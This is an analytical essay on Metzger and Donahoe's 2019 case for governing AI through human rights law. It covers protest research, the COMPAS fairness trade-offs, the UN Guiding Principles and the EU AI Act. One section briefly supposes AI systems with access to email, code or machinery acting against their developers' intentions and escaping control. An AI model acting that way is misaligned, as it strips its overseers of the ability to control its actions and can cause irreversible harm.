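# Megan MacDuffee Metzger on human rights as a framework for AI governance

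## Metzger's career and the human rights instruments behind her argument

Megan MacDuffee Metzger is a political scientist who studied how protesters use social media and then worked on the governance of digital technology at Stanford University. In a 2019 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, she and Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, argued that governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) through existing international human rights law and principles rather than create a new ethical foundation.

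In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Donahoe and Metzger (2019) welcome the ethical principles for AI that Google, Microsoft and several coalitions had already published, but point out that these have no authority with anyone who did not help draft them. They argue that human rights make a better framework because they put the human person at the centre, cover most of the harms people fear from AI, give duties to both governments and companies, and already have wide international acceptance. The twelve-page article is a policy argument with no dataset or experiment, whereas Metzger's earlier work relied almost entirely on data.

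### Research on protest and social media

Metzger earned her doctorate in politics at New York University, where she was a graduate research associate in the Social Media and Political Participation (SMaPP) lab. The oldest entry in the lab's list of her publications (CSMaP, *Megan MacDuffee Metzger*) is a June 2013 analysis of Twitter use during the Taksim Square protests in Turkey. Most of the later entries are about Ukraine.

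In November 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych declined to sign an association agreement with the European Union, and crowds filled Independence Square in Kyiv. The protests, which became known as EuroMaidan, ended with him fleeing the country. The SMaPP Lab began collecting tweets with the main protest hashtags on 25 November, a few days after the first gathering, and had more than 3.6 million three months later. It released preliminary results on 28 February (SMaPP Lab, 2014). Metzger and Pablo Barberá did the analysis under Joshua Tucker, the lab's co-director.

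They found that protesters used Facebook and Twitter for different purposes. People organised on Facebook. The main protest page drew more than 125,000 likes in its first two weeks. Its posts, mostly in Ukrainian, covered where to find free tea and a warm room, which flyers to print, and how to avoid being provoked by government agents. As the violence grew, organisers set up more pages to find lawyers for people under arrest and to coordinate medical help.

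Twitter use started small, with about 120,000 tweets in the first weeks, of which 33 percent were in Ukrainian, 28 percent in English and 24 percent in Russian. Yet 69 percent of the users whose location the lab could establish were tweeting from inside Ukraine, so many Ukrainians must have been writing in English. Metzger and Barberá interpreted this as an attempt to address the outside world. That is plausible, though the location figure covers only people who let Twitter show where they were. The later numbers are harder to interpret. Users sent about 250,000 protest tweets in the 24 hours after the violence of 18 February, and the English share rose from 44 to 53 percent over a few days. Foreigners may have joined the conversation, or Ukrainians may have switched to English to draw them in, and the lab's data fit either explanation.

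Metzger and Tucker (2017), in *Social Media and EuroMaidan*, examined the same events using interviews from Kyiv in the summer of 2014 and other researchers' work. They trace the protests to a Facebook post of 21 November 2013 in which the journalist Mustafa Nayem proposed that everyone go to the square if a thousand people commented that they would come. They also report a survey by the political scientist Olga Onuch, in which 37.2 percent of protesters said they had come at least partly because they read on Facebook that their friends were going. The interviews revealed activity that public posts could not show. People planned riskier activities in private messages, and one man who had raised money on Facebook for a field hospital said the collectors eventually insisted on taking every donation in person, for security.

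The state also monitored people. Metzger and Tucker cite Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries' political freedom, which reported that files on opposition figures' social media activity turned up in Yanukovych's residence after his fall. In January 2014 people near the square received a text message telling them they were "registered as a participant in a mass disturbance".

The essay could not establish how far online activity changes what people do offline, and it lists that question first for future research. The lab had approached the question indirectly the year before. In *Big Data, Social Media, and Protest*, Tucker, Nagler and colleagues (2016) searched the Turkish and Ukrainian data for patterns that would count against any link between social media and taking part in protest. They reported evidence of a "potentially important role" for social media. This kind of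 test can refute a hypothesis, but passing it is far from enough to show that social media use causes people to protest.

Metzger was also lead author of *Tweeting Identity?* (MacDuffee Metzger, Bonneau and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether moments of political tension pushed Ukrainians back towards their preferred language on Twitter, as one would expect if EuroMaidan were fundamentally a conflict between Ukrainian and Russian identities. The main finding was that no such shift occurred. After Russia annexed Crimea, users who preferred Ukrainian and users who preferred Russian both began to write more in Russian, which the team had not predicted.

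The widest survey of this research is *How Social Media Facilitates Political Protest* (Jost, Barberá and colleagues, 2018), an article in *Political Psychology* that Metzger co-wrote with seven others. It draws together studies of protest movements in the United States, Spain, Turkey and Ukraine and describes three mechanisms. First, people pass on practical news about transport, turnout, police, violence, and medical and legal help. Second, both supporters and opponents of a protest exchange motivating messages about anger, fairness, belonging to a group and the group's chances of success. Third, the shape of an online network affects who sees a message and whether an attempt to organise succeeds, and that shape may differ between the political left and right. The article leaves open whether social media are "profoundly shaping" political participation, as many people claim.

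A study of Occupy Wall Street, the American movement against economic inequality, supports that caution. It suggests that a kind of message can be common in protest networks without being what brings people into the street. *Digital Dissent* (Langer, Jost and colleagues, 2019), which Metzger also co-wrote, analysed 23,810 tweets from the day of the movement's May Day demonstration in 2012 and another 664,937 that 8,244 users had sent in the two weeks before. Identification with the group and liberal ideology both predicted participation. Users who expressed anger were either no more likely to take part or less likely.

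Donahoe and Metzger cite none of this research in their article on AI. The article's notes cite UN documents, company principles, journalism and advocacy groups' reports.

### Stanford and the Global Digital Policy Incubator

By April 2019 Metzger was a research scholar and associate director for research at the Global Digital Policy Incubator, a programme of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). The Incubator, which held its launch event in October 2017, was meant to bring governments, technology companies, academics and civil society together to work out norms for the digital world. Stanford CDDRL's *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford* lists four areas of work, including governance that relies on AI, and describes the task as finding "new articulations" of existing human rights and humanitarian law. Stanford CDDRL's *Global Digital Policy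 Incubator Mission* likewise describes the aim as reinforcing existing human rights law while showing how it applies to digital life. The 2019 article therefore extends the Incubator's original position to AI.

Donahoe, its executive director, had spent much of her career advancing that position. She was a technology litigator in Silicon Valley before President Obama made her the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, where she served from 2010 to 2013. In 2012 the Council adopted by consensus its first resolution on human rights on the internet, which affirmed that people's offline rights deserve the same protection online. She and Metzger later cited the resolution as evidence that a framework from the 1940s still fits new technology. After Geneva, Donahoe was director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch. In September 2023 she took leave from Stanford to become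 the State Department's first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy*, 2023). She has since left that post.

Metzger's own writing at Stanford focused more on evidence. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gathered more than 100 experts to discuss what platforms should do about deepfakes and other doctored media. *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, 2019) contains four short papers written for these meetings. In the third, which she wrote alone, Metzger examined which responses work. She judged a response by whether it reduced the number of people who saw a false item, and whether it reduced the number who believed it.

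Removal reduces exposure most, but only on the platform that removes the item. Facebook claimed that "downranking", which makes an item less prominent in users' feeds, reduced its spread by about 80 percent. Limits on forwarding in WhatsApp slowed the spread of content roughly tenfold, although the most viral items still reached everyone in the network. Metzger found no public research on demonetisation, which stops an account from earning advertising money.

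Beliefs were harder to change. Warnings worked better before people saw an item than afterwards, and "rated false" worked better than "disputed". Only two studies had tested responses to synthetic video. In one, by Google's Jigsaw unit, about 70 percent of participants recognised a fabricated video when they had to click past a warning page first, compared with about 50 percent when the notice appeared inside the video. In the other, a debunking within a deepfake of Barack Obama reduced viewers' uncertainty, but the roughly 16 percent who believed the fake continued to believe it. Metzger concluded that platforms do best to keep people from seeing such material.

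The memo reflects what researchers knew in 2019. Much of it extrapolates from work on false text, and the 80 percent figure is a company's own. Video generators have since improved so much that we can probably learn little about today's fakes from the Jigsaw percentages. The memo also leaves aside whether platforms should remove or demote what people post, which a companion memo took up.

Fourteen months later, Metzger co-wrote *A Rights-Respecting Digital Policy Agenda* (Wainscott, Metzger and colleagues, 2021), for which the team interviewed human rights specialists for 45 minutes each about what the incoming Biden administration should do. Several questioned the emphasis on elections, remarking that the public worried about political deepfakes when the most common harm from the technology was pornography depicting women without their consent. Almost all gave the same top recommendation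 on AI, which was to settle on a clear strategy grounded in human rights before regulating any single use. They also wanted regulators to begin with systems already in use, such as police facial recognition and algorithms in the criminal courts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had chosen them for their contributions to human rights and digital policy. Donahoe and Metzger had already cited the work of two of the 22 experts named in the report, David Kaye and Mark Latonero, in support of their argument.

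In the same period, Metzger co-wrote two reviews of national AI strategies with Charles Bradley and Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital. She appears to have left Stanford since. The Org's *Megan Metzger*, an undated entry in a third-party staff directory, lists her as a senior UX data scientist at Microsoft Security, with Stanford, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Meta as past employers. This is weaker evidence than an employer's own page would be.

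### The Universal Declaration, the covenants and the Guiding Principles

The framework that Donahoe and Metzger want to apply to AI consists of four documents, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

The oldest is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in Paris on 10 December 1948, in the aftermath of the Second World War. It lists rights that every person holds regardless of country or regime, including life, privacy, free expression, a fair hearing, work and an adequate standard of living. Its commitments fall mainly on governments. Because it is a declaration rather than a treaty, states voted for it but did not ratify it, and it does not bind them by itself. Many lawyers hold that parts of it have become customary international law, which binds states without their signature, though they disagree about which parts.

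The General Assembly followed the Declaration with two treaties in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects such things as privacy, free expression and a fair trial, while work, health and education come under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Lawyers call the three documents the International Bill of Human Rights. Each covenant binds only the states that ratify it. The civil and political covenant requires states to respect and secure its rights from the outset, while the economic and social covenant requires them to take steps, as far as their resources allow, towards achieving its rights in full over time. A state therefore has a firmer obligation to someone whose private messages it reads unlawfully than to someone who loses a job to automation.

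The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, have each signed but not ratified one of the two covenants. The United States signed the economic and social covenant in 1977, and China signed the civil and political covenant in 1998.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies as well as governments. Governments keep their legal duty to protect people from abuse, including abuse by companies, while a company has a responsibility to respect human rights in its own products, services and operations. To meet that responsibility, the company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and reporting the harm its business may do to people's rights. The Guiding Principles are a standard of conduct and create no new obligations in international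 law, but a national legislature can make the same steps compulsory by statute.

Donahoe and Metzger pass over some of these differences. They cite articles of the Declaration when they match rights to AI harms, and they name the two covenants only in a footnote. For privacy they cite Article 12 of the Declaration, although the binding rule is Article 17 of the civil and political covenant. This matters less for a state that has ratified both covenants, since they repeat most of the rights in the Declaration. It matters more for a technology company, because none of the four documents binds companies directly, and human rights law applies to them only if a government is willing to regulate.

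## People at the centre, and which rights cover which AI harms

Donahoe and Metzger make a comparative case. They do not claim that human rights law already solves the problems of AI, only that it is "the best resource we have" for dealing with them. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI needs a single framework that covers the whole range of harms, gives roles to both governments and companies, and has support around the world.
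2. The ethics codes that companies, professional bodies and coalitions have written do not meet that standard.
3. The existing human rights framework does.
4. Governments that negotiated a new global framework now would probably agree on weaker commitments to human dignity.

They conclude that governments and companies should govern AI through the existing framework and put their effort into working out how to apply it.

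The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and they give four reasons for it: human rights focus on the person, cover AI's harms, assign duties to both governments and companies, and are widely accepted. The first two reasons concern what the framework contains, so one can test them by checking how far the rights cover particular harms.

The second premise is a little hasty. *Governance with teeth* (2019), a report published the same month by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, separates three approaches to governing AI: ethical principles, technical work on fair and transparent systems, and existing human rights law. Donahoe and Metzger group the technical work with the ethics codes, listing the organisation Fairness, Accuracy, and Transparency in Machine Learning alongside Google and Microsoft. But a mathematical limit on what a fair system can do applies to every company,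 even one that never signed an ethics code and can ignore it. One such limit matters a great deal for the example of bias that Donahoe and Metzger cite.

### Judging AI by its effect on each person

Donahoe and Metzger reason that because human rights belong to persons, anyone who uses them to govern AI must assess a system by how it affects people and their rights. They think this matters most where machines take over roles that people used to hold.

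A welfare office might use software to decide who is eligible for benefits, which is one of the uses that worries them. A manager could defend the software by showing that it costs less and makes fewer mistakes on average than the staff did. Under a human rights approach that defence is incomplete, because the office still owes a claimant who wrongly lost her benefits an explanation and a way to have the decision corrected. An ethics code could promise the same, but many measures of a system's success don't consider what she is owed.

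The focus on the individual is a drawback when a harm is spread thinly over many people. Donahoe and Metzger worry that software that selects information to suit each user's preferences may undermine free choice. Suppose it slightly narrows what each of 50 million people read before an election. The effect on public debate could be serious, yet hardly any of them could show that someone had violated their own right to seek information. The complaints procedure under the civil and political covenant is open only to individuals who claim to be victims of a violation, and courts that hear human rights cases usually require a victim too.

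Other harms are severe, but the person harmed cannot see them. A defendant with a high risk score sees only her own score, so she cannot tell whether the software makes more mistakes about people of her race. Somebody has to collect thousands of scores to find out.

Donahoe and Metzger do not discuss either problem, but the framework offers some help with both. Several of its provisions concern conditions that people share. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration requires genuine elections, Article 28 entitles everyone to a social order in which they can fully realise their rights, and both covenants open with the right of peoples to self-determination. A human rights impact assessment can also examine a whole population before anyone complains. These tools are more useful to regulators than in court, because an official looking for a harm spread thinly across many people can find grounds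 in the framework for acting on it, while the people who suffer the harm will mostly have weak cases.

A different objection is that humans may not be the only ones who matter morally. Risse (2019) raised this in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, two months before Donahoe and Metzger's article appeared. He suggested that in the long term people may have to live with machines that are intellectually and perhaps morally superior to them, though he called this "highly speculative".

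At least one large AI company takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October, prohibits abusive behaviour toward its Claude models from 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing remain allowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the ban with the company's inquiry into whether AI systems could have such interests.

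Pope Leo XIV took the opposite side on 30 October, when he told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican that machines are "tools, not persons". He gave two independent arguments. The first, quoted in Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026), is that AI systems have no experience: they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. The second is that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving the people they harm to face "a faceless entity", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

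The argument from accountability is the stronger of the two because it holds even if he is wrong about experience. A developer could use a legally separate AI system to avoid liability, much as owners use a company with no assets. But this is an argument against legal personhood, which Anthropic's ban does not confer. The ban is a contract term between Anthropic and its users that Anthropic can withdraw, and it gives Claude no claim against anybody. One could consistently accept both the ban and the Pope's warning about responsibility. Anthropic and the Pope differ over whether AI systems might have experiences that matter, and nobody has a reliable way to settle that.

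The damage to the 2019 argument is limited. Infants and convicted criminals have human rights, so people do not need to be the cleverest or most virtuous beings to have them, and the arrival of a superior machine would not take them away. But Donahoe and Metzger's stronger claim that the challenges of AI "do not require new normative principles" would fail, because the Universal Declaration covers only human beings. Many countries protect animals through separate welfare laws, and legislators would need something similar for AI systems if they turned out to have interests.

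### Matching rights to harms

Donahoe and Metzger support their claim about coverage by going through the Universal Declaration and pairing its articles with concerns about AI.

| Articles of the Universal Declaration | Right | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair machine-based decisions, especially those governments rely on |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons that escape human control, and an arms race to build them |
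| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process of law | Lack of transparency, fairness and accountability when AI affects people's rights |
| 12 | Privacy | Loss of privacy and exposure of personal data |
| 19 | Freedom of expression, including access to information | Algorithms that moderate content and select what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Association, peaceful assembly and democratic participation | Effects on human agency, civic groups, political participation and elections |
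| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to AI |

The list is broad, and other writers of the time also saw a wide overlap between AI harms and human rights. Risse thought that AI engages "just about all rights" in the Declaration. *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Andersen 2019), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, found that many of the problems are old ones that AI makes worse through its scale. If that is correct, it is a good reason to begin with existing law.

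The pairs are not equally strong, however. Donahoe and Metzger write that the right to privacy "addresses" the loss of privacy, but that the rights to work and to a decent standard of living "can guide" decisions about displaced workers. The weaker verb is accurate, because Article 23 makes unemployment caused by AI a government concern but does not specify whether to tax automation, retrain workers, pay them an income or slow the technology down.

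This objection from vagueness applies to some degree to every row. An official can know which right is at stake in a decision and still not know what to decide. Defenders of human rights law can answer that the law includes more than the text of each right. For example, under Article 19 of the civil and political covenant, a government that restricts expression must have a basis in law, pursue one of a few listed aims, and show that the restriction is necessary. Lawyers have applied that test to newspapers, broadcasters and websites for decades, while a company's promise to be "fair" or "responsible" has no comparable record. This answer is good for privacy and expression, where there are many decided cases, but weaker for work, where few cases would help with automation.

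### The COMPAS risk score

On bias, Donahoe and Metzger cite ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of COMPAS. COMPAS is commercial software from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It calculates a score from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

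Reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial, so the reporters kept only the scores from that stage. They then searched court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, grouping medium and high scores as "higher risk".

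| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. It was 805 out of 1,795 for black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants, so this harmful error was almost twice as common for black defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk. White defendants benefited from this error more often.

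Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the software's higher-risk scores proved correct about equally often for both groups (63 and 59 percent). Statisticians call this predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. They preferred a closely related test, calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

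Both sides had their numbers roughly right, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the rival measures in one equation. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of higher-risk scores that prove right, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

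This follows from counting the flags in a group of *N* people. The software correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people and makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different *p*, their false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had given both groups the PPV and FNR it had for all defendants together, about 61 and 37 percent, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

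Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same be true of people who do not. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close to all three requires being close to one of those cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

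Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The 51 and 39 percent above are therefore probably too high as well. But correcting the error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence.

Article 7 of the Declaration is a better source for a right to non-discrimination than Article 2, which Donahoe and Metzger cite. Article 7 guarantees equal protection of the law, while Article 2 forbids distinctions in how people enjoy the Declaration's other rights. Equal protection is also in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that the United States ratified in 1992. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, counts a measure as discriminatory if its purpose or effect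 is to deny people equal enjoyment of their rights. It allows differences in treatment that rest on reasonable and objective criteria and serve a legitimate aim.

Under human rights law, Northpointe or the county could not end the matter by pointing out that nobody intended to treat black defendants worse. The difference in error rates would put the burden on the authorities to justify the score. They would also have to defend using new arrests to measure reoffending, as Northpointe does and ProPublica did. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent is itself a product of discrimination. Lack of intent is a much stronger defence under the US Constitution, where a claimant must usually prove a discriminatory purpose.

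The rights to a remedy and a fair hearing give an even clearer answer. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe called its calculations proprietary and declined to share them, and defendants can rarely find out the basis of their scores. That is a problem whichever measure of fairness is correct, since a defendant cannot challenge a score without knowing how the software produced it.

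The right to "equal protection" can reasonably be read as requiring either equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for each group, and general treaty wording does not specify which. Mathematics cannot settle the choice either, because fairness is, as Chouldechova puts it, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

She does show that the stakes depend on how courts use the score. If a high-risk label always leads to a harsher penalty, black defendants who would not have reoffended receive harsher penalties on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The gap equals the increase in the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a label that added 30 days in jail would produce an average gap of about six days. If the label leads to extra support instead, the same errors may not harm these defendants. A lawyer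 who starts from the right to liberty would therefore ask first whether a court should jail anyone on a prediction that is wrong about four times in ten, and only then how to distribute the mistakes. I think this is the human rights approach's strongest point on COMPAS, but Donahoe and Metzger do not mention it.

Their use of the case is rather thin. They cite it for the claim that biases in training data can become entrenched while appearing objective. Biased data may well be part of the problem, but the two proofs hold even for perfect data, so cleaning the data would not have removed the need to choose between two kinds of equality. Both proofs had been public for about two years when the article appeared.

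### Systems that act against their developers' intentions

The 2019 article gives little attention to the fear that machines will come to control society. Donahoe and Metzger link this fear to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as technology that would match or exceed human reasoning and say "may never exist". Experts disagreed about this. Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, cite a November 2018 talk on whether one can rule out AGI in the near term, and an essay that takes the contrary view.

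The remark has aged badly. By late 2026 AI models matched or exceeded human experts at many kinds of reasoning, and people were giving them long tasks to carry out alone. Anthropic wrote in October that over the past year Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work", and the company added controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Whether such systems count as AGI depends on the definition. The more important mistake was to assume that loss of control requires AGI. A system with access to email, code or machinery can act against its developer's intentions even if it isn't cleverer than the developer.

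In their defence, very little of their argument depends on the forecast. They write that people should judge new applications by their effect on rights "as machines grow more capable", and a person who loses her savings or her liberty has the same rights however intelligent the system was. The developer's intent also matters less than one might think. A state's duty to protect life covers foreseeable threats from private actors, and under the UN Guiding Principles a company should look for harm that its products may cause, intended or not. Human rights law would keep responsibility with people and institutions, as the Pope also asked.

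But most of this depends on somebody being able to control the system. The table deals with loss of control only in its row on Article 3, and only for weapons. Remedies come after the harm and help little if it is very large or irreversible. Donahoe and Metzger say that preventing damage is better than repairing it, but to prevent it a developer needs to know whether a model will keep following instructions once it is in use, and no article of the Declaration helps with that question. A regulator could rely on the right to life to demand tests before release, but would still need engineers to advise on which tests to demand and whether a model that passed them was safe.

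## What governments and companies each owe

Donahoe and Metzger's third reason for governing AI through human rights is that the framework already divides responsibilities between governments and companies. If a regulator demands tests before a model's release, for example, someone has to carry them out, pay for them and answer for the harm they miss. Donahoe and Metzger thought the division suited AI particularly well because private firms' products affect so much of life, often in opaque ways.

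### Protect, respect and remedy

The division of responsibilities between governments and companies comes from the UN Guiding Principles. A government breaches its duty to protect if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies, not every time a company harms someone.

A company's responsibility to respect rights applies even where national law is weak or unenforced. Governments must make sure that victims can reach a court or another effective body, and companies should help remedy the harm they cause or contribute to. A remedy can be an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again.

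Donahoe and Metzger write that firms have responsibilities to "respect and protect" human rights, and to remedy violations, when their own products, services and operations are involved. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) assign the duty to protect to states alone. A company with that duty would have to guard people against harm by others, so a maker of facial recognition might owe something to a man whom a competitor's product misidentified.

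In practice, the gap between what governments and companies owe is narrower. Under Principle 13, a company should try to prevent harm that a business partner does with the company's products, even if the company did not contribute to that harm. So a firm that sells facial recognition to the police should try to stop them from using it to track peaceful protesters.

The article's wording on remedy departs further from the Guiding Principles. Under the Principles, a company whose only connection to a harm is through a customer may help the victims but does not have to. Donahoe and Metzger also present published due diligence reports as a general expectation, while Principle 21 expects formal reports only from companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm. All three differences make companies' responsibilities look stricter than they are.

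### Due diligence for a hiring tool

Suppose a company plans to sell software that ranks job applicants. Its human rights due diligence would begin by identifying whom the software could harm and how. The company should start as early as possible, because decisions made at the contract stage can raise or lower the risk, and it should consider every internationally recognised right. Discrimination is the obvious danger, but software that reads applicants' social media also affects their privacy, and software that marks down gaps in employment may penalise people for having been ill. The company has to consider the risks to applicants as well as its own risk of being sued by them.

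The company should also consult the people affected, but this is difficult because its customers are employers, and many of the people its software harms will never learn that it ranked them. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot consult people directly can turn to independent experts, so this one could consult trade unions and disability organisations.

How the company should respond to a problem depends on its part in it. If its model ranks women lower because of the training data, the company is causing or contributing to the harm and should stop. If an employer uses sound software to screen out union members, the company should use whatever leverage it has over that employer, such as contract terms or the power to cut off access. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would hurt anyone. Somebody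 at the company needs the authority and budget to do this. If the company cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible.

Next, the company should track whether the response worked, using figures such as each group's rejection rate, along with complaints from applicants. It should tell outsiders enough to judge the response, while respecting legitimate commercial secrets. If its software has wrongly kept someone from getting a job, it should help to put that right, perhaps through a complaints channel that can get the application reconsidered, but it should not use that channel to keep the applicant from going to court.

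The company should repeat the assessment before the launch, before any major change and at intervals afterwards. This is demanding in AI because a developer may replace the model underneath a product several times a year. The company may also depend on others' choices. BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, points out in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* that decisions by data vendors and other suppliers can have cascading effects on rights, although most media attention goes to a few leading laboratories.

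### What the 2019 article proposes

Donahoe and Metzger's practical proposals would make parts of this process routine. They start with transparency about the algorithms that governments and businesses use to make decisions. They cite David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who wanted platforms to explain how AI selects what users see and to let them opt out. Twitter had recently given users that choice. Opting out works for a news feed, but it would be of little use to defendants scored by COMPAS, who had no say in whether a court used it.

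"Human rights by design" means considering a technology's effects on rights while developers are still building it. Donahoe and Metzger suggest that developers ask what it will mean for the rights "of the people who use it". This is too narrow because judges and jail officials used COMPAS, but its mistakes harmed defendants. The test in the Guiding Principles is better because it covers everyone who may be affected.

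Human rights impact assessments are the main tool for this work, and Donahoe and Metzger recommend Microsoft's as a model. The Guiding Principles require a company to assess its impact on human rights but allow it to do so within a broader risk assessment, as long as that assessment covers all recognised rights.

Governments should also take care over the AI they buy. The Guiding Principles firmly support this proposal. Under them, a state keeps its human rights obligations when it contracts out a service and should use its contracts to promote respect for rights. But Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, quotes a UN working group's finding that states are "largely procuring and deploying AI systems without adequate safeguards", such as human rights impact assessments.

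Donahoe and Metzger also want technologists to learn about human rights, policymakers to learn about technology, and all students to learn about both. They call for "clear consequences" when governments or companies fail to comply, but do not say what the penalties would be or who would impose them. This omission matters because the rest of the programme depends largely on goodwill.

### Whether companies do it without being made to

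The main objection to relying on the Guiding Principles is that they do not bind companies. A firm can skip due diligence or do it superficially. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), an account of a UN panel in Geneva, warns against treating due diligence as "a compliance exercise completed before the product ever arrives".

The record so far supports the objection. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reviewed 200 large technology companies. It found that 77 had published AI principles and 41 had included respect for human rights in them, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it had done a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI it developed, bought or used. Microsoft came closest, having commissioned an assessment of technology licensed to law enforcement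 agencies, so Donahoe and Metzger had picked a relatively good example.

These figures measure disclosure, and some companies may have done thorough assessments that they kept private. But the Guiding Principles ask companies to "know and show" that they respect rights, and a company that keeps its assessment private hasn't shown this. Investors with more than $11 trillion in assets have raised AI governance and due diligence with companies, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), but the gap in disclosure remains.

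The natural reply is that a legislature can make due diligence compulsory. The Guiding Principles recommend a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. At the Geneva panel, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argued that companies already have the procedures they need and that the problem is implementation and enforcement. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this reply because it makes one part of due diligence a legal requirement.

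### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the duty to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". Fundamental rights is the EU's term for the rights in its own charter, which overlap heavily with international human rights. The duty falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, and it covers three groups:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* connects with areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing;
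- organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

The assessment applies only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that it excludes critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Neither an ordinary private employer that buys the hiring software nor the company that built it has to make the assessment, even though the Act treats hiring as high-risk. Developers do have a separate duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

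The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The rest of the assessment matches some steps in the Guiding Principles more closely than others.

| Step | Guiding Principles | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Consider all recognised rights, as early as possible | List the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, before first use |
| Consult | Speak to affected people, or to independent experts if that is impossible | No requirement |
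| Act | Prevent or reduce the harm | Describe human oversight and the measures planned in case a risk materialises |
| Track | Check whether the response works | Update the assessment if the deployer considers it out of date |
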